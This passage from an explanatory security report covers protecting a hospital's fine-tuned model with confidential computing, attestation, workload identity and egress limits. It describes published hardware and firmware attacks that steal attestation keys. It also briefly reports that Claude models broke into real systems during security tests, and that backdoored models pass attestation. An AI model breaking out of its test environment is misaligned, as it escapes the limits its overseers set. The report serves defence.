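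Clients outside the cluster need fresh evidence too, but a processor can't produce a new report for every request. The certificate service therefore signs the current time, and the server that receives outside traffic includes this signature in its next report. The signature works as a nonce because nobody but the certificate service could have produced it in advance. Clients accept the report for a few minutes.

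Asad and colleagues report no benchmarks, but they estimate that each pod's virtual machine needs a few hundred extra megabytes of memory and takes tens of seconds to start through a cloud provider.

### dstack: separate evidence for pods that share a machine

*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes dstack-capsule, a system that runs many pods in one confidential virtual machine and gives each pod its own attestation evidence. The system uses TDX, Intel's technology for such machines. The researchers work at the phone maker OPPO and at Phala, the company behind dstack.

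TDX has registers that combine hashes in the same way as a TPM's. If the node recorded every pod there, the value would change whenever a pod started, and a verifier would need the node's full history to interpret it. Yang and colleagues use the registers only for the operating system and a node agent. They put the pod's identity in a separate 64-byte field, which the processor signs along with the registers each time it produces a report. The agent fills this field with a hash:

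report data = SHA-256(caller's data, pod ID, hash of the pod's specification, workload ID)

The specification includes the pod's container images, commands, environment variables and storage. When a pod requests evidence, the agent gets the pod's identity from the kernel. In a test, a pod that claimed another pod's ID received evidence with its own ID.

Some programs that set up storage and networking need special privileges on the node. Once they are running, an irreversible software switch makes the node reject every new pod that asks for such privileges. The node also refuses "kubectl exec" by default. The design assumes that the cloud operator and a pod's developer may collude against the user. It doesn't cover side channels (leaks through timing and similar clues), flaws in the processor's microcode or denial of service.

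Yang and colleagues compared their system with Confidential Containers on a machine with 64 GB of memory:

| Measurement | dstack-capsule | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Time to start a pod | 6.25 s | 8.85 s |
| Memory overhead | 793 MB per node, plus about 2 MB per idle pod | About 2,075 MB per pod |
| Idle pods that fit | 86, limited by a Kubernetes setting | About 30, limited by memory |

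A pod could get its evidence in about 24 milliseconds. For the hospital's 40 internal services on a single node, the memory overhead would be about 83 GB with Confidential Containers and under 1 GB with dstack-capsule. Kata allocates 2,048 MB to each virtual machine by default, so a smaller setting might reduce the difference. An extra 2 GB hardly matters for a model server with 140 GB of weights.

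The comparison by Yang and colleagues probably describes the test hardware incorrectly, because it lists the processors as Intel's Ice Lake, a generation older than the first Intel servers with TDX. Yang and colleagues are also mistaken that Confidential Containers can't prove which containers are running, because its operators can set it up to tie a policy on permitted containers to the processor's report.

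Sharing a machine also weakens isolation. An attacker who escapes from one pod into the shared kernel could take over the node agent and request evidence in any pod's name, and the registers would still hold the approved start-up values.

dstack-capsule doesn't support GPUs yet, so the hospital can't use it for its model. The node-level form of C8s fits better, since the hospital reserves whole nodes for the model server. The hospital could also apply the same idea without C8s by putting its build pipeline's public key into the measured node image, configuring the node to reject container images without a matching signature, and disabling `kubectl exec` on those nodes.

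### What the protection costs

In benchmarks from 2026, protecting both the processor and GPU reduced a server's throughput by anywhere from almost nothing to more than a third. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented Google Cloud server for Mozilla. Schambach and colleagues used an H200, and Asad and Grunseid used B200s, which are newer still. Each team ran the same models with and without protection.

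Wang and colleagues divide the lost throughput by the throughput in confidential mode, and Schambach and colleagues seem to do the same. This makes the loss look larger, because throughput is lower in confidential mode than in normal mode. The table gives every loss as a share of normal throughput.

| Benchmark | Hardware and model | Throughput lost | Delay before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
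| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Mistral-7B | 15.0% | 21.8% longer |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% | 27.8% longer |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200, Llama-3.1-8B | About 26–39% | 11–38% longer |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% | 58% longer at the highest load |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200, Qwen2.5-72B, tuned software | Median 1.2%, worst case 6.5% | – |
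| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned software | About 3% | – |

Software settings probably explain much of this range. Asad and Grunseid found that the GPU calculates at almost the same speed in confidential mode. The delay arises mainly when the main processor sends the GPU a command, because each command goes through an encrypted channel and takes about 12 microseconds longer. A model generates text in steps, one token per conversation at a time, so:

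extra time per step ≈ number of commands × 12 microseconds

In a test with a 9-billion-parameter model, each step needed about 185 commands, for a calculated delay of 2.2 milliseconds. The measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79. The fixed delay matters less when each step handles more conversations. Schambach and colleagues saw the same pattern. The gap between tokens grew by 74% in the worst case but by only about 35% with large batches.

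Operators can remove most of this delay. NVIDIA's software can record a series of commands and replay them all with a single command. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the penalty from 141% to 4%. The standard serving software also made the GPU wait while each token was copied to the CPU. A patch that copies tokens in the background eliminated most of that loss.

The slowdown from linking several GPUs is harder to remove. On B200s, encrypting the links reduces their bandwidth by 10 to 18%. MiniMax-M2.7's throughput fell by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, but by about 14% when its answers were very short. Training on eight GPUs, which requires them to exchange data constantly, was 10 to 13% slower.

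Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which would benefit from low figures. But they publish their worst results, and their formula accounts for the delay they measured. It is unclear how much the same tuning would help on older GPUs.

Average overhead can understate the delay that confidential mode adds at peak load. In Wang and colleagues' test, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached its maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode and about 40 without it. At 32 requests, the median wait for the first token was 20.8 seconds in confidential mode and 2.9 seconds without it.

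None of these tests matches the hospital's setup, a 70-billion-parameter model split across H100s. If the hospital's 20 servers were already fully busy, it would need one more to make up for a 3% loss, but four or five for the losses Wang and colleagues measured. They suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity at first, then testing with real traffic. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory, so the 140 GB model would fit on a single GPU and avoid the encrypted links.

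### What a verified machine can still do wrong

NVIDIA also says that Confidential Containers doesn't cover storage outside the protected hardware or isolation that relies on software alone. If the model server writes patients' conversations to an unencrypted disk, the provider can read them.

A backdoored model also passes attestation, because a measurement shows "identity, not behavior", as Asad and colleagues write in their primer on AMD's processors. If the hospital unknowingly trains its model on poisoned examples and then approves the model, the server still matches its reference values and the broker releases the key.

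A poisoned library in the approved model server could read the decrypted weights and the patients' prompts, and send them to any address the network rules allow.

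## How hardware protection has been broken and what remains of it

The key broker releases a model key on the assumptions that the host can't read a confidential virtual machine's memory and that nobody can sign a valid attestation report for a machine that lacks this protection. Researchers broke both assumptions on Intel and AMD server processors in 2025 and 2026. Some of their attacks require opening the server, while others need only control of the host's software.

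### Attacks by someone who can open the server

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attacked the connection between a server's processor and its memory. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot, and recorded the traffic passing through it. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but they spent less than $1,000 on second-hand parts and assembled them with tweezers and a simple soldering iron. They disclosed the attack in October 2025 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026.

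The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but the encryption is deterministic:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

While the encryption key stays the same, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program writes each patient's test result, positive or negative, to one address, and the interposer records the ciphertexts A, A, B, A. An observer who learns that the first patient tested negative knows all four results without having the encryption key. A signing key can leak in a similar way, because the order in which a program reads known values from memory while signing can depend on the signing key.

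On Intel servers, Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to extract an attestation key from a fully patched machine with Intel's best status, "UpToDate". With the key, they could sign reports for machines that had no protection. The attack takes about 15 minutes, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a June 2026 assessment by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual.

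Researchers ran two GPU applications, one of them a chat interface for a language model, without any protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not have to break the GPU, because a verifier normally relies on software in the confidential virtual machine to report on the attached GPU, and a forged processor report can describe a virtual machine that doesn't exist.

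AMD's Zen 5 processors, its newest at the time, have a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor. It doesn't hide traffic on the memory connection, and Chuang and colleagues extracted a program's own signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine. AMD's attestation key stays inside the Secure Processor, whereas Intel's passes through main memory. The hospital would be at risk even if the attestation key stayed safe, since a technician who stole the private key of the model server's certificate could pose as the server and read the prompts.

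Two related attacks came out shortly before TEE.fail. WireTap, from the same two universities, used a similar interposer against older DDR4 memory and SGX, an Intel technology that protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine. The attack took under 45 minutes. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, both observed and altered memory traffic. Its interposer made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, which gave the attacker read and write access to SGX-protected data (Intel, 2025).

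### Why one stolen key matters beyond its own machine

An attacker who wants the hospital's fine-tuned model doesn't need physical access to the provider's servers. The attacker can buy one suitable Intel server, extract its attestation key at home, copy the encrypted weights from the provider's storage in an ordinary data breach, and then ask the hospital's broker for the model key.

The attacker creates a report containing the broker's nonce, the approved measurements, which are seldom secret, and their own public key, then signs it with the stolen key. The report passes every check, so the broker encrypts the model key for the attacker, even though no confidential virtual machine exists.

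However, the attacker can't change the chip's identity. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) points out that the chip maker's certificate ties the stolen key to the processor it came from. A broker that accepts only processors on a list of specific chips would therefore reject this report. Standard attestation has no such list and accepts any genuine processor of an approved type, anywhere in the world.

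### Attacks that need only software

Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, the EPYC 7003 series (Milan), derive their attestation keys. They tested an EPYC 7413. The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to rewrite the chip that stores its firmware, for example through the management controller, but does not have to open the server. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand an attacker with this access.

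AMD had designed the keys so that nobody could pass off old firmware as new. Each firmware version has a number from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the processor gets the secret for version v by hashing a root seed 255 − v times. Version 21's secret takes 234 hashes and version 3's takes 252, so version 21 can compute version 3's secret with 18 more hashes. Version 3 can't compute version 21's, because nobody can reverse the hash. But anyone with the root seed can compute every version's secret and forge a report for any firmware, including versions AMD hasn't released yet.

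AMD disagrees that this calls for action. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) describes the first step, running unsigned code on the Secure Processor, as "a legacy attack" that the company mitigated in 2021. The notice also lists embedded EPYC 7003 chips and some Threadripper PRO workstation processors as affected. It doesn't cover the second step, extracting the seed, but Shen and Qin reproduce AMD's reply that this step depends on the first and needs no action.

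The patch stops the attack while it is installed. But Milan's boot ROM can't be changed and accepts old firmware, so an attacker who controls the firmware chip can reinstall a vulnerable version. AMD's fix relied on attestation to expose such a downgrade, and the stolen seed defeats that check, so patching doesn't restore trust in a Milan report. The hospital should refuse these processors, which its broker can do because AMD uses a separate certificate chain for each generation.

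Intel's confidential virtual machines have had software flaws too. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google reviewed Intel's code with Intel's help. The review focused on features added since the first version, including live migration, which moves a running virtual machine to another server. The new version had 34,862 more lines of code. One flaw let a malicious hypervisor take over a confidential virtual machine completely. Four others leaked confidential memory from the TDX module, the Intel software that manages these machines. Intel has fixed all five, and Google found no evidence that anyone had used them against its customers.

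Shen and Qin also summarise two other 2026 attacks on SEV-SNP. Fabricked changes how an AMD processor routes memory traffic during start-up to bypass the protection. StackWarp exploits a fault in how processor cores share work, and can corrupt data or redirect a program inside the virtual machine. AMD has issued updates for both.

Another attack, BadAML, does not need a flaw in the processor. The host gives each virtual machine ACPI tables, which describe its hardware and can contain small programs that the operating system runs. A malicious host can use these programs to change the kernel's memory from inside the protected area. If the start-up measurement leaves out the tables, the attestation report still looks correct. The hospital should therefore ask whether the provider's firmware measures the tables, and include the approved measurements in its reference values.

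### What updates and revocation can repair

Chip makers give their firmware security version numbers, which appear in every attestation report. After a serious flaw, Intel can start TCB recovery, in which it releases fixed components and marks machines with older ones as out of date. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* adds that everyone involved has to deploy the updates. The hospital has to raise the minimum version in its broker's policy. If the provider is slow to patch, the hospital must either accept that the model server can't restart or run it with a known flaw.

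A serious AMD flaw disclosed in 2025 let a host administrator load malicious microcode, the lowest-level instructions in the processor. AMD fixed the flaw with an update, and a confidential virtual machine can confirm from its attestation report that the server has it.

Revocation can block a stolen key only after someone discovers the theft. TEE.fail used a bot to issue fake attestations signed with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers with a current list reject these attestations, but verifiers with an old copy still accept them. The hospital should make its broker fetch the list regularly and refuse requests if its copy is too old.

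| Weakness | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in firmware, microcode or the TDX module | Install the update and refuse older versions | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Stolen Intel attestation key | Revoke its certificate | Undetected thefts and outdated revocation lists |
| Root seed extracted from a Milan processor | None for the chip; revoke it or refuse the whole generation | Any broker that still accepts Milan |
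| Deterministic memory encryption | New processors | Anyone who can open the server |

An Intel server can also be reset to generate new keys. Sakurai suggests that organisations do this when they deploy a machine, in case somebody tampered with it during delivery. The reset protects the new keys, but the old ones remain usable until Intel revokes them.

### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD both say that attacks like TEE.fail are outside what their products promise to protect against. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) therefore announces no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves the company's earlier position unchanged. Intel declined to issue a CVE number for WireTap or Battering RAM because it had published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021.

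A later technical paper from Intel (2026) sets out the limits more precisely. The encryption and access controls protect secrecy and integrity against software attacks, and prevent those attacks from restoring old data. Secrecy is only "partial" against physical attacks. It holds if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, as a thief would after pulling a memory module out of a server, but not if the attacker can watch it change. Nothing prevents a physical attacker from restoring old data.

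Researchers reply that customers often buy hardware protection to guard against whoever holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues found this gap in several blockchain services, where anyone could join with their own server by presenting a valid attestation. NVIDIA's architecture for shared AI servers has a similar problem, because model owners distrust the operator, whose employees can open the servers.

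Asad and colleagues note that under AMD's design, customers trust the provider with the hardware but not with the hypervisor. This division makes sense at a large provider, where remote administrators have no physical access to the servers and technicians can't log in to the hypervisor. It makes much less sense at a small hosting company where one person does both jobs.

The vendors' documents support their position that physical attacks are out of scope, but AMD has begun to defend against some of them. It now checks for duplicate memory addresses at start-up, in response to the earlier BadRAM attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) announces fixes for another attack that requires physical access, on processors from Milan to the current generation, even though AMD considers it out of scope. AMD could make both fixes in firmware, but Intel has told researchers that it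 can't change its memory encryption through an update. Intel therefore had little to offer existing customers against TEE.fail, even if it had considered the attack in scope.

Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, called its goal of removing the host from the trust boundary a bad threat model. She argued that the technology's real use is to make forced disclosure of customer data too expensive. This claim is narrower than those in most marketing, and the evidence supports it better.

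### Proof of location and ownership

Several schemes add a signed statement of who controls a processor or where it is. A verifier compares the identity in that statement with the one in the attestation report. Sakurai compares the main ones:

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Works with | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's VLEK | A cloud provider registered with AMD | SEV-SNP | Not intended for other organisations |
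| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement | The machine's owner | SGX and TDX | Intel only |
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Intel, AMD and Arm | A prototype |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The provider, through a TPM | Confidential virtual machines | Adds 300 to 550 milliseconds and the TPM's own flaws |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several independent organisations | Registered machines | Costly inspections and a majority vote |

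TEE Anchor is Sakurai's own design, so the comparison favours it. In tests, TEE Anchor added about 5 milliseconds to verification. The Arm test used an emulator because no production hardware existed.

These statements also have to expire or be withdrawn, for example when a provider sells a server. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) says that Intel's format has no way to withdraw one. Intel's software makes them valid for five years by default, so a server sold two years into that period could carry a valid statement of its former ownership for three more. The paper recommends shorter periods.

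Support from the big cloud companies was uneven in June 2026, according to the Ritual engineer's assessment. Microsoft's Azure signed proof that a confidential virtual machine was running in its cloud. Google didn't do this for ordinary confidential virtual machines, though its managed container service issued signed tokens and a broader solution was reportedly in development. Amazon's Nitro enclaves came with Amazon's signature, but their memory wasn't encrypted, so they didn't protect against an insider with physical access.

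The hospital could use a simpler method that Chuang and colleagues also mention, in which the broker accepts only processors on a list. Because the hospital rents 20 whole servers, the provider can give it the processors' identities at delivery. Somebody has to update the list whenever the provider replaces a processor. This would stop the attacker with a server at home, but not a technician who tampers with a listed machine. It wouldn't make Milan safe either, because an intruder on the host could extract the seed of a listed processor.

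### Physical controls and stronger encryption

Proof of a machine's location is useful only to the extent that the location is secure. Large data centres have guards, cameras and biometric locks, so an outsider with an interposer would struggle to get in. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which proposed Data Center Execution Assurance, also assumes that a provider would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain by tampering. That assumption is reasonable for the company as a whole, but less so for a bribed technician, who doesn't bear the company's losses.

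A government could also order a provider to cooperate in secret. The provider would still have to attack the hardware or obtain keys from the chip maker to read encrypted memory. The Ritual engineer believes chip makers probably keep the necessary keys, but calls the scenario speculative. A provider can more easily hand over data that leaves the protected area unencrypted.

The lasting fix is encryption that produces a different ciphertext each time it encrypts the same data. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers did this, but its protected memory was limited to 512 MB. Intel dropped this feature when it raised the limit to 1 TB for servers. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix.

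Newer Intel servers have an optional integrity mode that stores a short authentication code with each piece of memory. It helps against attacks like Battering RAM, but it doesn't stop an observer from recognising repeated ciphertext. The codes also take up space otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server less reliable. Programmers can protect a few especially sensitive values by mixing in fresh random data at every write, but this would be impractical for a whole language model.

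### Which attackers the hospital still keeps out

| Attacker | Does confidential computing still keep them out? |
|---|---|
| A provider's administrator with ordinary tools | Yes |
| A thief who takes memory modules from a server | Yes |
| An intruder who controls the hypervisor and firmware | On newer processors with current firmware, yes, until someone finds another flaw. On Milan, no |
| An outsider with an attestation key stolen from another Intel server | Only if the broker checks which processor signed the report |
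| A technician who can open the server and put it back into service | No |
| A provider that tampers with its own hardware, willingly or under orders | No |

The hospital should still use confidential virtual machines, because remote intruders and curious administrators are far more common than technicians who physically tamper with servers. The NHN Cloud intruder, for example, was a remote attacker whose malicious code reached the provider's hypervisors. But the hospital's contract has to cover the people who can enter the data centre. It can require a record of each visit and the presence of two people whenever anyone opens one of the 20 servers.

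The broker can help enforce this. Fitting an interposer normally requires switching off the server, which then needs the model key again when it restarts. If the restart doesn't match any maintenance the provider announced, the broker can withhold the key until somebody has inspected the machine.

All 20 servers run the same model, so a successful physical attack on any one of them would expose the weights, and the hospital couldn't recall a stolen copy. If the hospital can't accept that risk for weights trained on patient records, it should keep that model in its own building or use the public model.

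## Giving each workload an identity and limiting what it can reach

A confidential virtual machine doesn't stop the software inside it from connecting to other services, so a poisoned library in the model server could still send prompts to an outside address or try to reach the patient records. The hospital can limit the damage by giving every program its own identity, allowing it to open only the connections its work requires, and capping how much data it can send out of the cluster.

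### Names and certificates for programs

Traditional firewall rules identify a program by its network address. This works poorly in Kubernetes, where a replacement pod gets a new address and another service may get the old one. Proxies and load balancers can also hide the caller's address from the service that receives the call (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023). Their guideline, *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (NIST SP 800-207A), recommends keeping some network rules and adding rules based on cryptographic identities.

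Passwords and API keys identify a program better than a network address does, but they often stay valid for years, and anyone who copies one can use it. Companies also have too many of them to manage by hand. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) puts the number of machine identities at more than 80 for every human one, counting identities such as service accounts, API tokens and AI agents. A workload identity replaces these passwords and keys with a short-lived credential that a running program receives automatically.

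The usual standard is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), which gives each program a name in the form of a web address. The hospital's agent might have this one:

spiffe://hospital.example/ns/clinical/sa/records-agent

The first part, "hospital.example", is the trust domain, and one authority issues all identities within it. The rest gives the agent's namespace (a named section of the cluster) and its Kubernetes service account. The name is included in a certificate, usually in the X.509 format that websites use.

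SPIRE, the reference software for SPIFFE, has a central server and a helper program on every node. It issues a certificate as follows:

1. The helper contacts the server and proves which node it is on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider or a key held in a TPM.
2. The server gives the helper its own certificate and the list of workloads that may run on that node.
3. When the agent starts, it asks the helper for an identity over a local connection. It needs no password.
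4. The helper asks the node's kernel which process is calling, then asks the kubelet which pod, service account and container image that process belongs to.
5. If the answers match an entry on the list, the helper hands over a private key and a certificate signed by the server. The certificate lasts an hour by default, and the helper renews it about halfway through.

The helper holds the keys of every workload on its list, so an intruder with administrator rights on the node can take them all. The hospital should therefore register the agent only for the separate group of nodes where it runs. An intruder who controls the model server's nodes then can't get the agent's identity from them.

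The kubelet only reports what it receives from the Kubernetes API server, so an intruder who controls the API server could start a malicious pod under the agent's service account and obtain a genuine certificate. The hospital can make this harder by adding the approved image's digest to the agent's entry.

### Making attestation a condition of the certificate

A document from the cloud provider proves which machine is requesting a certificate, but not what the machine is running. To prove that as well, the helper can send the processor's attestation report with its request. The server passes the report to a verifier and signs the certificate only if the measurements match the reference values. As with the key broker, the report has to include a hash of the helper's public key. C8s, the system for clusters with an untrusted control plane, works similarly.

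The hospital could also combine SPIRE with its existing key broker. SPIRE can admit a node that presents a one-time token, and the broker can hold that token until attestation succeeds. This needs little new software, but SPIRE then renews the node's certificate without requiring new evidence. If the hospital later withdraws its approval of a firmware version, it has to remove the affected nodes itself.

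Repeating attestation at every certificate renewal would remove them automatically within one certificate's lifetime. It still wouldn't detect an intruder who took over the kernel after start-up.

### Mutual TLS and the service mesh

Mutual TLS requires both sides of a connection to present a certificate, whereas ordinary TLS between a browser and a website requires one only from the website. Programming mutual TLS into 40 services would take a lot of work and could easily introduce mistakes, so many organisations install a service mesh, which puts a small proxy called a sidecar next to each service. A control plane distributes certificates and rules to the sidecars, which act as policy enforcement points.

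When the agent requests a patient's record, the mesh handles the call in five steps:

1. The agent sends an ordinary request, and its sidecar intercepts it.
2. The sidecars of the agent and the records service exchange certificates. Each checks that the trusted authority signed the other's certificate, that it hasn't expired, and that the other side holds the matching private key.
3. They agree on keys and encrypt the connection.
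4. The records service's sidecar reads the agent's SPIFFE name and looks for a rule that permits this request.
5. It passes the request on or refuses it.

The rules can be much more specific than a firewall's. In an example from Chandramouli and Butcher, one service may send another only GET requests, which read data, and only on port 443 and under the path "/public". The hospital could likewise let the agent read patient summaries but not delete them or export the whole database.

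Ideally, services would authenticate each other for every request. Chandramouli and Butcher consider this too slow and recommend authenticating once per connection, then closing the connection when the certificate expires or after as little as 15 to 30 minutes. A caller whose certificate the hospital has just revoked may therefore still have access until the connection closes.

Each request to the records service should also identify the user it is made for. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend exchanging the user's login credential for a short-lived signed token that every service along the way checks. If a nurse asks the agent for a summary, the records service can refuse to return the records of any patient the nurse isn't allowed to see. Without the token, the agent needs permission to read every patient's record, and anyone who hijacks the agent gets the same access.

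They also require that no program can bypass an enforcement point. A sidecar meets this requirement only in part, because it shares a pod with the program it controls. Malicious code with enough privileges in the pod can change the settings that redirect outgoing traffic and bypass its own sidecar. It can't switch off the records service's sidecar, but it could still connect to an outside address, so the hospital has to block that connection from outside the pod.

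### Denying connections by default

Network segmentation divides a network into zones and restricts the traffic between them. In Kubernetes, an administrator can start with a rule that selects every pod in a namespace and permits no connections in either direction. Each permitted path then needs an outgoing rule for the caller and an incoming rule for the receiver. Kubernetes' network rules can only add permissions, so one broad rule undoes many narrow ones. A network plug-in has to enforce the rules, and if it doesn't support them, Kubernetes still accepts them but no traffic is blocked.

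To write the list of permitted paths, Chandramouli and Butcher suggest observing the traffic and then locking it down. The hospital's staff could explain 124 of the paths in their recording, but the hospital may not need them all. Suppose a reporting service polls all 39 others, and another 15 paths serve features that nobody uses any more. If the reporting service reads a nightly copy of the databases instead and the hospital retires the old features, 70 of the 1,560 possible paths remain:

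70 ÷ 1,560 = 4.5%

The hospital needs both the network rules and the mesh. A network rule blocks a connection even if malicious code has bypassed its sidecar, but it can't tell a request to read one summary from a request to export the database. The mesh can, but it usually handles only some kinds of traffic. Chandramouli and Butcher conclude that the combination is more secure than either alone, and that the mesh lets administrators keep the network rules simple enough that they rarely need to change.

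### What a thief of one credential can still reach

The 40 services have 70 ÷ 40 = 1.75 outgoing paths each on average. An intruder who steals the billing service's private key and certificate can therefore call about two services instead of 39, and only with the methods that billing may use. To go further, the intruder has to exploit a flaw in one of those two services to take it over. If the paths didn't overlap, the intruder could reach about five services in two steps and ten in three. The number of steps varies widely between services, though, and those that many others depend on, such as the records service, are usually only one or two steps away.

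A copied certificate stops working within an hour, but an intruder who stays inside the billing service receives each new one. The network rules should also stop anyone from using the copy on a machine outside the cluster. Anthropic described similar measures in its February 2026 risk report. Privileged cloud accounts at Anthropic must reauthenticate every hour, and sensitive systems reject even valid credentials that come from outside approved networks.

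An incident at Anthropic shows both the value of these limits and a gap in them. In April 2026 the company learned that contractors at its data-labelling vendors had exploited a flaw to get an API key. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. They did not reach model weights, customer data or the company's core networks. Nobody at Anthropic had noticed the misuse before an outside tip. The company closed the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but Mythos Preview had been exposed for about two weeks.

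### Limiting what leaves the cluster

Egress rules can restrict the destination and volume of traffic leaving the cluster. An egress gateway is a proxy that all outgoing connections must pass through. It can check the caller's identity against a list of permitted destinations. Such a list would have stopped the LiteLLM malware of March 2026 from sending stolen keys to the attackers' domain. The gateway can also hold the passwords for outside services, so the programs behind it never have access to them.

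Limiting the rate at which data can leave a workload slows the theft of a model, because model weights are large. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could copy the hospital's 140 GB of weights in about 19 minutes. At 10 megabits per second, the theft would take about 31 hours, which gives the security team time to notice it.

Such a low limit can be practical because text uses little bandwidth. If each of the 20 servers produces 2,000 tokens per second at about four bytes each, their combined output is 160,000 bytes, or about 1.3 megabits, per second. A limit of 10 megabits per second would leave plenty of room. Software updates and backups need more, so they should use separate routes with their own rules.

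The limit protects smaller things much less:

| What the thief takes | Size | Time at 1 Gbit/s | Time at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full model | 140 GB | 19 minutes | 31 hours |
| The model compressed to 4 bits per parameter | 35 GB | 5 minutes | 8 hours |
| An adapter from fine-tuning | 400 MB | 3 seconds | 5 minutes |
| 100,000 patient summaries of 2 KB each | 200 MB | 2 seconds | 3 minutes |
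| An access key | 100 bytes | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

The adapter matters most to the hospital. Fine-tuning can produce this small add-on file instead of a complete new set of weights. Because the base model is public, a thief needs only the adapter to rebuild the hospital's version. Even if the hospital retrained all the weights, a thief might need only a compressed record of the differences from the base model.

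The limit also has to apply to the whole cluster. If each of the 20 servers had its own allowance of 10 megabits per second, a thief could send a different part of the model from each one and finish in about 93 minutes. A thief could also avoid raising an alarm by staying well below the limit for weeks.

Intruders can also steal data through permitted channels. If the allowed destinations include a cloud storage service, an intruder can upload files to their own account there. Stolen data can also leave in the model's answers or in DNS lookups.

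### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the best-known use of this idea at an AI company. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits on the flow of data out of the environments that hold its model weights. It called the measure experimental, unlike controls that other companies already used, such as requiring a second person to approve access to weights. It aimed to lower the limits until even a thief who had compromised much of the rest of the system could hardly finish copying the weights before being detected. Anthropic also found that it had to learn where its data was going to set the limits, which improved its ability to detect attacks.

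In February 2026, Anthropic still listed these controls among ten notable protections for its weights, which it described as "multi-terabyte". At 10 megabits per second, a 2 TB model would take about 18.5 days to copy, so the method suits Anthropic better than the hospital. Anthropic said that its protections were not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or states with new methods of attack. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the next report, found the same ten controls, with the caveats on six redacted. Anthropic's reports don't give the rate limits, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

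Anthropic saw the limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026 it doubted that such networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, though the prototypes lacked matching physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

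A simple mistake can break isolation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models could reach the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic automatically tests its own infrastructure for such errors, for example by checking that two nodes barred from exchanging traffic can't do so.

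### Traffic between GPUs

Sidecars and Kubernetes' network rules apply only to traffic that passes through the operating system's networking code, and much of the traffic between GPUs bypasses that code. NVLink connects GPUs directly, without using the ordinary network. Remote direct memory access (RDMA) lets a network card read or write another server's memory without involving either server's kernel in each transfer. Operators use RDMA mainly for training and for models too large for one server.

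Sending this traffic through proxies would make it far too slow. An H100's NVLink connections can carry 900 GB per second in total, while Asad and Grunseid measured encryption at 13.9 GB per second on one processor core. At that rate, encrypting traffic at NVLink's full speed would occupy about 65 cores per GPU.

Operators therefore separate customers in the hardware:

| Connection | How operators restrict it |
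|---|---|
| NVLink | They divide the GPUs into groups, and the switch chips carry no traffic between groups |
| RDMA over InfiniBand, a specialised network | They assign each port to one or more partitions, and ports discard packets from other partitions |
| RDMA over Ethernet | They use separate virtual networks and filters on the switches, or network cards that apply rules outside the server's operating system |

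These methods identify a port or a GPU but not the program that uses it. Everything inside one partition belongs to the same implicit trust zone, so a partition should serve only one customer and preferably run only one job. The B200 can also encrypt NVLink traffic, and some network cards can encrypt RDMA over Ethernet.

The hospital splits its model across eight GPUs in one server. All eight belong to the same virtual machine, so their NVLink traffic never reaches another customer. The hospital doesn't need RDMA for this and should ask the provider to leave it disconnected. With a 400-gigabit-per-second RDMA connection, an intruder could move the weights to another server in about three seconds, then send them out from there if that server had a looser egress limit.

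### Attacks on the zero trust system itself

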